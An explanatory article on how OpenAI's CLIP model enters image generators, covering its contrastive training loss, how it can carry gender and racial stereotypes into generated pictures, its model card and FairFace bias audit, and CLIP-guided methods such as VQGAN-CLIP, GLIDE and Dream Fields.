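# How CLIP shapes what image generators produce

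## What CLIP is and where it enters an image generator

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. Comparing the vectors therefore measures how well an image fits a piece of text.

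OpenAI made CLIP for research into how robust image classifiers are and how well they generalise, according to its *Model Card*. Developers of image generators, the programs that draw a picture from a written prompt, soon adopted it. Some used it to turn the prompt into numbers, others to steer the picture as it took shape, choose training images or rank results. CLIP learned from web captions, which reflect the habits of the people who write them, including their stereotypes. How much those habits shape generated pictures depends on what CLIP does in a given system and on some details of its training.

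### How CLIP learns to match images with captions

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe training CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from public web sources. They found the pairs by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and taking at most 20,000 pairs for each. They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but it learned slowly because the text that appears with images varies so much. They then switched to the easier task of predicting which whole caption goes with which image, and measured a fourfold gain in efficiency over a simple word-predicting model. CLIP therefore only has to tell a picture's caption from other captions, without describing the picture, and its training rewards learning anything that helps with that.

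Each training step uses a batch of N image-caption pairs. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for each caption. The program scales all embeddings to length one, so that only their direction matters, and then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. The results form an N-by-N table with the N true pairs on the diagonal and the N² − N false pairs elsewhere. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each table had over a billion cells.

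Write s<sub>ij</sub> for the similarity of image i and caption j. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is then

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left[-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}\;-\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ki}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first half treats each row as a multiple-choice question about which of the N captions belongs to the image. The exponentials turn the row into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right caption. The second half does the same down the columns, from caption to image, so the loss is called symmetric cross-entropy. Losses of this kind are also called *InfoNCE*, a name that goes back to *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Training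 adjusts it along with the encoders. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the multiplier 1/τ at 100. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that τ had reached 0.01 by the end of training, the lowest value the cap allows.

An example batch of three images, with invented numbers, shows the effect. CLIP's training crops each image to a random square. In this batch, the crop leaves only a woman's face from a photo of a nurse and only a man's face from a photo of an engineer. The third image is of a dog.

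| | "nurse on the night shift" | "engineer at the site office" | "our dog at the beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman's face | **0.26** | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| man's face | 0.25 | **0.26** | 0.12 |
| dog | 0.11 | 0.09 | **0.30** |

At τ = 0.01 the first row becomes 26, 25 and 10. The exponentials stand in the ratio 1 to 0.37 to practically nothing, so the right caption gets a probability of 1/1.37, or 0.73, and a loss of 0.31. The second row comes out the same and the dog's row adds almost nothing, which makes 0.209 on average. The columns give 0.209 as well, and so does the whole batch. (At the starting temperature of 0.07 the first probability would have been only 0.51.)

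If the encoders learn to associate women's faces with "nurse" and men's with "engineer", the four cells in the upper left corner might each shift by one hundredth, to 0.27 for the true pairs and 0.24 for the false ones. The probability of the right caption then rises to 0.95 and the batch loss falls to 0.032. This improvement comes from the sex of the face, since nothing about nursing is visible in the picture.

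In a batch with a male nurse and a female engineer, the same shift counts against the right answers, and the loss rises to 0.876. If one batch in ten is of that kind, the average loss is 0.117, still lower than the 0.209 with no stereotype. If three in ten are, the average is 0.285, which is worse than no stereotype, but a shift a quarter as large gives 0.189, which is better. The loss therefore moves an association towards the strength that the data support rather than to the extreme, and even a loose regularity gets some weight.

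There is a general result behind the arithmetic. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, consider the loss in the limit of very large batches and ask which similarity function would minimise it. The answer, up to a constant, is the pointwise mutual information of image x and caption y:

$$g^*(x,y) = \ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} + \text{const}$$

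The numerator is how often the two occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if captions were paired with images at random. If women's faces appear with "nurse" captions twice as often as chance, the ideal score is ln 2, or 0.69, higher than it would be at the chance rate. At a temperature of 0.01, that comes to 0.007 of cosine similarity. The formula has no term for why things occur together, so the uniform that nurses wear and the habit of casting women in stock photos of nurses affect the score in the same way. The same is true of SigLIP, a later relative of OpenAI's CLIP. SigLIP applies a sigmoid function to each cell of the table separately, but *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) treats both models as estimators of the same kind of ratio.

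Real encoders fall short of this ideal. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) objects that a bounded similarity cannot equal pointwise mutual information, which is minus infinity for pairs that never occur. It adds that closer approximations to mutual information do not seem to give better representations. CLIP's temperature weakens the first objection, because dividing by 0.01 stretches the range to ±100, but another limit remains. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a proof that embeddings of d numbers cannot reproduce the ideal table exactly once its rank exceeds d + 1. CLIP therefore holds a compressed approximation. Presumably, though this is an inference rather than a proven result, such an approximation keeps broad patterns, such as the sex of the person shown, before rare ones.

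In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added meaningless matching identifiers to images and their captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the altered data and trained a smaller model from scratch. Both models mainly learned the identifiers and neglected the rest of the content, and two countermeasures only partly helped. The experiment shows that contrastive training learns whatever separates captions. It leaves open how strongly the training picks up stereotypes, which are harder cues to learn than an identifier that always matches. The CLIP paper has some evidence on this. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photos of members of the US Congress and a list of 300 occupations. At a strict threshold, labels such as "lawmaker" ranked highest for both sexes. At a threshold of 0.5% probability, "nanny" and "housekeeper"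 appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. These associations were weak and ranked below a correct label, which is consistent with a loss in which similarity differences of a few thousandths matter.

### How a diffusion model draws from a prompt

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise of random strength to an image, and a network called the denoiser predicts that noise. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. At each of many steps, the denoiser predicts the noise and the program removes part of it, until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open generator, does all this on a compressed version of the image and decodes the result at the end, as *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (2024) describes.

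To make the picture follow a prompt, the denoiser is given a second input c, the condition. A text encoder turns the caption of each training image, and later the user's prompt, into vectors, which enter the denoiser through cross-attention layers. The first version of Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder and keeps it frozen, meaning that it doesn't change while the denoiser is trained. The denoiser's loss contains no CLIP similarity, so the frozen encoder can affect the picture only through c, that is, through which prompts it gives nearly the same vectors and which differences between prompts it leaves out of them.

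On its own, a conditioned denoiser tends to follow the prompt loosely. The usual remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition at random with some fixed probability, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At each step of drawing they then combine the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

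Here z is the noisy image and ∅ is the blank condition. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.) With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with s = 1 the result is the denoiser's ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the formula goes beyond that prediction. If a value is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, s = 7 gives 0.90. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion adopted the method.

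Ho and Salimans explain the idea through an implicit classifier proportional to p(z|c)/p(z), which measures how much likelier an image is with the prompt than without it. CLIP's pointwise mutual information contains the same ratio, but here a different network has learned it from different data, so guidance can sharpen a stereotype even in a system without CLIP. Suppose half the people in a generator's training images are women, but women make up 70% of the people in images with "nurse" captions. In the idealised case, a guidance scale of 3 cubes the 70% share of women and the 30% share of men, and after rescaling, 93% of generated nurses are women. Real samplers may not follow this calculation because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the difference between two network outputs is generally not the gradient of any classifier. The example is still a reason not to attribute every exaggeration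 at high guidance to CLIP.

Developers mostly judge such systems by two numbers. The CLIP score of an image and a text is the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, which some papers multiply by a constant; to score a whole model, testers average it over many prompts. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images and ignores prompts. A network trained to classify photographs, Inception, turns every image into a vector. The tester computes the mean μ and the covariance Σ of these vectors for real images (r) and for generated ones (g), and then

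$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

A lower FID is better. A generator that produces attractive photographs of the wrong thing can still have a good FID. Because FID measures distance from a reference set, being more balanced than that set doesn't improve a generator's score.

### The five roles of CLIP

CLIP affects the picture most directly when it serves as a loss. A program uses CLIP to compute the similarity between the prompt and the current picture, works out how to change the picture to increase that similarity, makes the change and repeats the process. It can change either the pixels themselves or a latent vector from which another network generates the picture. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) presents CLIP in the second arrangement. CLIP guidance can apply the same kind of adjustment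 at every denoising step of a diffusion model. These methods favor any change that increases the similarity, even if the user wouldn't consider it an improvement.

In DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, one network predicts a CLIP image embedding from the prompt, and a second network generates an image from that embedding. The embedding describes the image fairly completely, so the second network has to invent only the details it leaves out, even though the system does not maximise CLIP similarity.

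In open models, CLIP has most often been used to encode the prompt, through its frozen text encoder. Its influence is less direct in this role, because the denoiser learns from its own training images what an image for each vector should look like, and CLIP determines only how the vectors are positioned relative to one another.

Before training a generator, people have also used CLIP to filter image-text pairs collected from the web, keeping only those with a high enough similarity score. LAION, the family of open datasets used to train Stable Diffusion, was built this way, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out that LAION still relies on OpenAI's original model for filtering. Once a generator is trained, CLIP can score its images. Developers compare models and settings by CLIP score, and a program can generate several images for a prompt and show only the one that CLIP ranks highest.

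### Inherited objectives and how to test for them

An inherited objective is a target that a system acquires from a component trained for another purpose, without its builders having chosen that target. The component makes some outputs more likely, or gets them selected, because of what it learned in its earlier training. For example, a company has inherited an objective if it picks CLIP to make pictures match prompts and gets more women whenever a prompt says "nurse". If it wants glossy portraits and picks a scorer for gloss, it has chosen that objective itself. The word "target" is literal when CLIP is the loss. When CLIP only reads the prompt, no part of the system maximises a CLIP quantity, so "target" is used loosely to mean the content that CLIP's vector for "nurse" adds to the image beyond what the user wrote.

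A generator can learn the same bias from its own training images. If most photos with "nurse" in the caption show women, a denoiser will draw women for "nurse" with any text encoder that can distinguish the word from others. Replacing CLIP would not remove this bias. The two sources of bias are harder to separate when CLIP was used to filter the training images, because the filtering may have caused part of the imbalance.

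Suppose CLIP, used as a metric, scores pictures of female nurses slightly above equally good pictures of male nurses. This error changes no pictures as long as the scores only appear in a paper. Once a developer uses the scores to choose a model or a guidance scale, the error affects the generator's output and falls under the definition.

Telling these cases apart requires an experiment that swaps only the CLIP component and checks whether the output changes. The training images, denoiser design, guidance scale and prompts must stay the same. Because any swap changes individual pictures, the comparison has to use a measured property of many images, such as the share of women among 1,000 pictures of nurses. The experiment is easy where CLIP is the loss or the scorer, since another model can be put in its place and the program run again. It is harder where CLIP reads the prompt, because the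 denoiser has learned to work with one encoder's vectors and another encoder's would be noise to it. A clean test there takes two training runs on the same images. Testing CLIP as a filter requires building the dataset twice and training on both versions.

A correlation between training data and model bias cannot replace the swap as evidence. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of the link between data and models, labelled the perceived gender of people in nearly 200 million image regions. For thousands of words for social roles and traits, it took the images that show only women or only men and have the word in the caption, and computed the share that show women. A linear fit on that share explained 57% to 71% of the variation in gender bias across roles in a CLIP model trained on the dataset, depending on the face and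 body images used as probes. The figures for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 were 64% and 63%. This is good evidence that associations between gender and caption words end up in both kinds of model, much as the contrastive loss would lead one to expect. It doesn't show how they reached Stable Diffusion. They could have come from its own training images, which have much the same origin as CLIP's, or through CLIP, which it uses to read prompts, and either route would produce the same linear relationship.

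The choice of replacement encoder matters too. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, but *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) observes that its models are closely tied to the original, because OpenAI's CLIP was used to filter the two billion image-text pairs of LAION-2B, on which OpenCLIP models are trained. If swapping one for the other leaves the pictures as skewed as before, the reason may be that both encoders learned the same association. An encoder trained only on text, such as Google's T5, has no such tie to CLIP. However, it also changes how well the generator follows long prompts, so a difference in the pictures can have more than one cause.

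## The CLIP model card and how CLIP was used

Along with CLIP, OpenAI published a model card, a short document describing what a model is for, its training data and where it fails. The card advised against deploying CLIP at all. Within two years, CLIP was part of the best-known image generators, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. OpenAI had mostly tested how CLIP labels pictures, which affects how much the advice should have worried the generators' developers.

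### What OpenAI ruled out

In the card, OpenAI calls CLIP a research output and names AI researchers as its main intended users. It puts "any deployed use case of the model", commercial or not, out of scope. It also advises against more limited uses, such as image search in a constrained environment, unless the developer has thoroughly tested CLIP on that task with a fixed list of labels. OpenAI explains that CLIP's performance varied so much with the choice of labels that each task needed its own testing. Surveillance and facial recognition are out of scope regardless of how well CLIP performs. OpenAI also limits use to English because it had not evaluated CLIP in any other language.

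The model card is less specific about the data. OpenAI collected image-text pairs by crawling a handful of websites and using existing datasets such as YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr photos and videos. It warns, without giving figures, that the data over-represent the societies most connected to the internet and therefore lean towards developed nations and younger, male users. This warning describes internet users rather than the people in the pictures, and young men may well post many pictures of women.

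OpenAI crawled only sites that had policies against excessively violent and adult images. Yet OpenAI's announcement post, *CLIP*, describes the training data as unfiltered, and Radford and colleagues call the pairs "unfiltered and uncurated". Perhaps OpenAI chose the sites with some care but did not filter what it collected from them. It did not intend the dataset as the basis for "any commercial or deployed model" and declined to release it. A generator that contains CLIP depends indirectly on that dataset.

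### The audit behind the card

The warning rests on tests that Radford and colleagues reported in the CLIP paper and *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) covers again. The main test used 10,000 photos from FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race, gender and age. The testers gave CLIP 14 labels that combined race and gender, such as "black female", along with four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP assigned each photo the label with the highest similarity. The model was ViT-L/14, the version whose text encoder Stable Diffusion later adopted.

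| FairFace group | Crime-related label (%) | Non-human label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4 | 14.4 |
| White | 24.9 | 5.5 |
| Indian | 24.4 | 7.6 |
| Latino | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| East Asian | 1.3 | 0.0 |

CLIP gave Black people a non-human label almost twice as often as it did people in any other group. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. The high crime-related rate for white people is harder to explain, since it doesn't match the usual stereotype. One possible reason is that captions seldom mention that a person is white, so the label "white male" would be a weak match for a white man's face and "suspicious person" could outrank it. If so, the rates in the table depend on how well the race labels fit as well as on how strongly CLIP connects a face with crime.

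CLIP gave offensive labels to children most often. According to OpenAI, it gave one of these labels to about 32.3% of people aged 0 to 20. When the testers added the label "child" to the list, the share fell to about 8.7%. In the breakdown by age from Radford and colleagues, the rate for ages 3 to 9 fell from 35.0% to 4.3%, while the rate for people in their twenties fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%.

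This result is the basis for OpenAI's advice to test each list of labels, but adding a label doesn't change what CLIP has learned. Suppose a photo of a boy has a similarity of 0.22 with "white male" and 0.23 with "suspicious person" (the numbers in this example are invented). CLIP picks "suspicious person". If the list also contains "child", at 0.26, CLIP picks that instead, but the similarity with "suspicious person" is still 0.23. A program that uses CLIP to steer a picture towards the prompt "a suspicious person" directly uses the picture's similarity with that prompt. It doesn't choose from a list of labels, so adding a label, the remedy that helped most in OpenAI's test, has no obvious counterpart in image generation.

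OpenAI also tested how well CLIP recognises gender, race and age in FairFace photos. Accuracy for gender was above 96% in every racial group, and it averaged about 93% for race and 63% for age. CLIP's image embeddings therefore hold detailed information about gender and race, which CLIP needs in order to associate either with other words. The results also show that a model can be similarly accurate across groups and still give some groups insulting labels much more often than others.

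For the photos of members of Congress, Radford and colleagues also used labels from commercial image-recognition services. CLIP more often attached words for hair and appearance to women, and "executive" and "doctor" to men. Since everyone pictured had the same job, differences in their work can't explain the difference in occupational labels.

The exact percentages depend on the modality gap as well as the labels. This gap is the distance between the centres of the separate regions where CLIP's image and text embeddings lie. *Mind the Gap* (2022) repeated the FairFace test on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, with 10,954 images. Shifting the embeddings to widen the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels for every race and lowered accuracy by only 0.0008. Crime-related labels became more common when the gap was too small, as did non-human labels when it was too large. Since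 a simple shift can change the rates this much, the audit is better evidence that CLIP has such associations than of how often they would appear in another use. Radford and colleagues said that their tests were not comprehensive and that developers would need to analyse bias for each deployment.

### How widely developers used CLIP

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, counts downloads of each one. On 23 August 2026, OpenAI's page for ViT-L/14 showed 6,420,782 downloads in the previous month. On 26 July, the equivalent figure for the smaller ViT-B/32 was 23,734,261. These counts show that CLIP was still heavily used five years after its release, but they are a poor measure of its use in image generation. Many downloads are for classification, search or research, and one automated system can account for many of them.

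The counts also leave out some use of CLIP in generators. The download pages for two versions of Stable Diffusion, CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* and Stability AI's *stable-diffusion-xl-base-1.0*, each include a copy of CLIP's text encoder, so downloading either generator doesn't add to the count on OpenAI's page.

The generators' designs are clearer evidence of how CLIP was used. OpenAI itself built DALL-E 2 (2022) around CLIP image embeddings. CompVis, a German university research group, used the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 in the first version of Stable Diffusion, released the same year, according to its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The company Stability AI kept that encoder in the larger SDXL (2023) and added a second one from OpenCLIP, according to its *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card*. The code in Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3.5*, which also runs Stable Diffusion 3, loads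 both encoders and Google's text-only T5.

FLUX.1 (2024), from the German company Black Forest Labs, also contains a CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder. Remudl's *clip-vit-L-14*, a repackaged copy of that encoder, lists three FLUX.1 models that use it, along with the generators Flex.1, Flex.2 and HiDream-I1. Later developers have increasingly moved to other text encoders, but for several years most leading open generators processed prompts at least partly with CLIP.

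### What the later model cards contain about CLIP

LAION, the non-profit organisation that produced the LAION datasets, trained several OpenCLIP models and wrote cards for them. LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14* lists "image generation guiding and conditioning" among the downstream uses. The card also repeats OpenAI's clause that any deployed use is out of scope. Both statements can hold if developers build generators with the model only for research and never offer them to the public. That was unlikely, because LAION trained this model on computers belonging to Stability AI, which was releasing image generators.

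LAION also copied OpenAI's explanation that "our safety assessment" had shown a need for testing on each task, but OpenAI had made that assessment on a different model trained on different data. LAION's own evaluation covers classification and retrieval, and its main result is 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark. The card names image generation as a use but includes no tests of generation or bias.

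The model cards for Stable Diffusion contain little about CLIP. CompVis names the encoder in one sentence and cites Google's image generator Imagen for the idea of using a frozen text encoder, although Imagen's own encoder was trained only on text. CompVis limits Stable Diffusion to research purposes and warns that it often treats "white and western cultures" as the default. It attributes this to the English-language training data from LAION-2B, which is plausible, but doesn't mention CLIP as a second possible source, even though OpenAI had warned of a similar skew in CLIP's data. CompVis also attributes the weak results with non-English prompts to the mainly English captions, without mentioning that CLIP's text encoder may make them worse.

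Stability AI's card for SDXL names and links both CLIP encoders, but its bias section is even shorter and keeps only the general sentence that image generators can reinforce or exacerbate social biases. The card also limits the model to research purposes, while linking to a public website where anyone could use SDXL for free. The *FLUX.1 [dev]* card, as reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI, warns that the model "might amplify existing societal biases" because it is a statistical model. It also allows commercial use of the generated pictures.

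One card does repeat part of OpenAI's warning. The first Stable Diffusion releases came with a safety checker, a CLIP-based program that checks finished pictures for sexual content. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* quotes OpenAI on the intended users and on the differences by race and gender in the FairFace test, but leaves out the clause against deployment. In place of test results, it has only the placeholder "More information needed".

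### Did the warning apply to image generators?

OpenAI released CLIP under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, and LAION did the same with its models. Developers were therefore allowed to use CLIP despite the restrictions in its model card, though this doesn't mean it was suitable for their purpose. A model card gives advice, and nobody has to accept its terms before downloading the model. OpenAI could have made the restrictions binding by writing them into the licence, as CompVis did with certain uses of Stable Diffusion.

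OpenAI also weakened the warning by building DALL-E 2 on CLIP embeddings and offering it to the public, which is odd if the company considered CLIP unfit for any deployment. One possible explanation is that the card calls deployment "currently" out of scope, and OpenAI could run further tests before releasing a product. But tests of OpenAI's own system would not have shown how CLIP behaves in the systems built by CompVis or Stability AI.

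A better defense of the developers is that the warning concerns classification. OpenAI justifies the ban by citing CLIP's sensitivity to the choice of labels, and a generator has no list of labels. OpenAI's *CLIP*, the page where developers download the code, also gives examples only of classifying images. On this reading, the developers of Stable Diffusion used CLIP for a purpose that OpenAI had not considered, and the FairFace results had limited relevance to their work. But this argument doesn't cover the safety checker, which classifies images in the kind of deployed system that OpenAI advised against.

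Even for the text encoder, the argument shows only that OpenAI did not test CLIP for generation. It gives no reason to think CLIP was safe for that use. The card lists 33 datasets on which OpenAI evaluated CLIP, but neither those evaluations nor the bias tests used CLIP as part of an image generator. In its own card, CompVis compares versions of Stable Diffusion at eight guidance scales on 10,000 prompts, but does not report measuring which people appear in the pictures.

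OpenAI's FairFace results would be hard to apply to Stable Diffusion, which uses a different CLIP output. The FairFace test compares an image embedding with one vector for the whole label. Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives no CLIP image embedding. CompVis feeds it the text encoder's "non-pooled output", which has a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word). CLIP's training loss never compares these vectors with images. A stereotype that appears in the FairFace test could therefore be weaker or stronger in the denoiser's input, and finding out which requires testing the images the generator produces.

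## Images, 3D objects and video made by maximising CLIP similarity

In 2021, programmers wrote software that generates images from a prompt, using CLIP as the loss and an image generator trained without captions. Only CLIP connects the prompt with the picture. If such a program keeps producing pictures of women for "nurse", the association must come from CLIP, unless the generator is bad at drawing men.

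### VQGAN-CLIP

*VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known of these programs, which had been public since April 2021. The digital artist Ryan Murdock developed a very similar technique at the same time but did not release it.

VQGAN, the generator, has an encoder that compresses a picture into a grid of vectors and a decoder that turns the grid back into a picture. Between these steps, it replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of vectors learned in training. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) explains that VQ-VAE, an earlier model of this type, produces sharper pictures because the codebook means the encoder doesn't have to average over fine details. In VQGAN-CLIP, the codebook also limits the decoder to combinations of parts learned from real pictures.

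The program works as follows:

1. It encodes an image of random pixels as a grid of vectors, the latent z. (To edit an existing picture, it starts from that picture instead.)
2. VQGAN's decoder turns z into an image.
3. The program takes many random crops of the image and flips, tilts or recolours them or adds noise.
4. CLIP computes an embedding for each crop and for the prompt. The loss for a crop is the squared angle between the two embeddings, and the program averages this over all crops.
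5. The program computes the gradient, which shows how the average loss would change with each number in z, and shifts z in the direction that lowers the loss. VQGAN and CLIP themselves stay the same.

Crowson and colleagues repeated steps 2 to 5 for 400 rounds per picture. Lowering the angle raises the cosine similarity. For example, reducing the angle from 78 to 73 degrees raises the similarity from 0.20 to 0.30.

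The crops are there because the gradient from a single image is very noisy. They also make it harder to lower the loss with a pattern of pixels that affects CLIP only at one exact position and size. Even so, many pictures had patches of unwanted texture, and Crowson and colleagues added a penalty on large values in the latent:

$$\text{Loss} = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i^2$$

The penalty pushes parts of z towards zero unless they lower the CLIP loss enough to outweigh the penalty. Shifting and rotating the crops also reduced clutter and repeated objects. The repeats are unsurprising, since the loss doesn't require an image generated from a prompt for one castle to contain only one castle.

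Crowson and colleagues asked raters how well pictures for 12 prompts matched the text, on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, the open generator minDALL-E 2.7, and two versions of OpenAI's GLIDE 2.3 and 3.3, even though the researchers used VQGAN-CLIP's first attempt and picked the best of five pictures for its competitors. But they chose the prompts themselves, and they told raters to put a good match above a good-looking picture. Most of the examples they print are also artworks ("an astronaut in the style of van Gogh"). The ratings therefore show that people often accepted pictures with high CLIP similarity as matches, in a genre where faults such as odd textures can pass as style.

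The program was slow, taking 188 seconds per picture on a V100 graphics card, compared with 10 seconds for the released GLIDE model. It was still popular because it needed no training and ran on free hardware. Crowson and colleagues count more than a dozen commercial apps and over 10 million uses.

### CLIP-guided diffusion and GLIDE

Crowson also wrote a program that steers a diffusion model with CLIP. The model had learned from ImageNet, whose pictures have category labels but no captions, so here too CLIP was the only link to the prompt. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, give the general formula for a guided step:

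$$\hat\mu(x_t|c) = \mu(x_t|c) + s\,\Sigma(x_t|c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\bigl[f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\bigr]$$

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the noisy image and c is the caption. The diffusion model produces a slightly cleaner image by sampling from a distribution with mean μ and variance Σ. CLIP's image encoder f and text encoder g give the similarity, and its gradient points in the direction that increases the similarity fastest. The guidance scale s determines how far the mean moves in that direction, and CLIP has no effect when s = 0.

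OpenAI had trained CLIP on clean images, but most of the images it scores during denoising are noisy. Crowson's program compensated with altered copies of the image and additional losses. Nichol and colleagues instead trained a new CLIP on noised images and gave its image encoder the noise level as an input. When they used it to guide an ImageNet model, the pictures looked at least as good as those from Crowson's program, without altered copies or additional losses.

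Their main experiment used GLIDE, OpenAI's own diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters. GLIDE has a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together with the denoiser on captioned images. The mean μ therefore already depends on the caption, and CLIP only adds a second interpretation of it. Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance, which uses no CLIP. They showed people pairs of pictures for captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday photos, and asked which was more photorealistic or fitted the caption better. From 1,000 comparisons per question they computed Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

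| | Match to caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

The Elo scores imply that CLIP guidance would beat no guidance in 69% of comparisons on how well the image matches the caption, but in only 52% on realism, where 50% would mean no difference. Classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance in 62% of comparisons on caption match and 71% on realism.

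The CLIP score reversed this ranking, rising much more with CLIP guidance than with classifier-free guidance, even though Nichol and colleagues computed it with one of OpenAI's public models and guided with their own noised one. They suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that strongly affect a network but mean nothing to a person. The human ratings fit this explanation but don't prove it, because CLIP guidance might instead exaggerate real features of the caption more than people like. In either case, increasing similarity under one CLIP model did more to raise the score from another CLIP model than to improve human ratings.

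Crowson and colleagues found the reverse in their own ratings, where GLIDE scored 3.3 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 with classifier-free guidance. They had only the small version of GLIDE that OpenAI released, which has 300 million parameters and was trained on filtered data. A weak generator probably gains more from CLIP, because CLIP's training data includes many things that are missing from the generator's. Their twelve prompts were also mostly artistic, which makes them a very different test from everyday captions.

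In OpenAI's safety tests, CLIP added such missing content. Nichol and colleagues had removed pictures of people, along with some violent images and hate symbols, from the small model's training data to make misuse harder. On its own, the model never drew a recognisable human in their tests. When they put it into Crowson's program, where the public, unfiltered CLIP guided it, it produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery. For "a happy person" it drew face-like objects. The generator still limited the results, since the same CLIP often got more recognisable pictures out of the ImageNet model.

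But some of the stereotypes in these pictures did not come from CLIP. Without CLIP guidance, the small GLIDE model still produced more pink toys for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys", and classifier-free guidance strengthened its bias towards churches for "a religious place".

### Dream Fields and the loopholes in CLIP similarity

The same approach works for 3D objects, and was especially attractive there because captioned 3D models are scarce. In *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that takes a point in space and returns a colour and a density, which is high inside solid objects and zero in empty air. To render a picture, a program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, weighted by how much light gets through.

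Normally a NeRF learns from many photos of one scene. Jain and colleagues had no photos, so they rendered the scene from a random direction at every step and adjusted the network to raise the CLIP similarity between the picture and the caption. They assumed that a caption fits an object equally well from every side. The full loss is

$$L = -\,g(I(\theta,p))\cdot h(y)\;-\;\lambda\,\min\bigl(\tau,\ \text{mean}\,T(\theta,p)\bigr)$$

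The first term is the negative similarity between the rendered image I and the caption y. Here θ is the network's weights, p is the camera position, and g and h are CLIP's image and text encoders. In the second term, T is the transmittance, the share of light that passes through the scene along a ray without being absorbed. This term rewards empty space up to a target τ of 88%, and λ sets its weight. Because of the minimum, emptying the scene beyond the target brings no further reward. The target starts at 40% and rises over the first 500 steps, since a high target from the start could make the whole scene transparent.

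Jain and colleagues needed the second term because optimising the CLIP loss alone produced scenes that had high similarity to their captions but looked wrong to people. The textures suited the captions, but half-transparent blobs floated in front of the camera and material filled the whole view.

The transmittance term was not enough on its own. A solid object that covers 12% of the picture gives an average transmittance of 88%, but so does a thin haze that blocks 12% of the light everywhere. On a plain white or black background, the optimisation produced the haze. Jain and colleagues then put random checkerboards, noise and textures behind the scene, which show through haze and lower the CLIP similarity. The transmittance term was still needed, because without it the optimisation filled the scene with opaque material to hide these backgrounds.

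When the camera moved through only a narrow range of angles, the program made flat shapes that looked right from the front, so Jain and colleagues sampled camera angles from the full circle. Objects also drifted away from the centre, which CLIP similarity doesn't discourage because the subjects of web photos aren't always centred. Jain and colleagues stopped the drift by confining the scene to a cube. All these additions enforce requirements that a person asking for a vase wouldn't think to mention and that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee.

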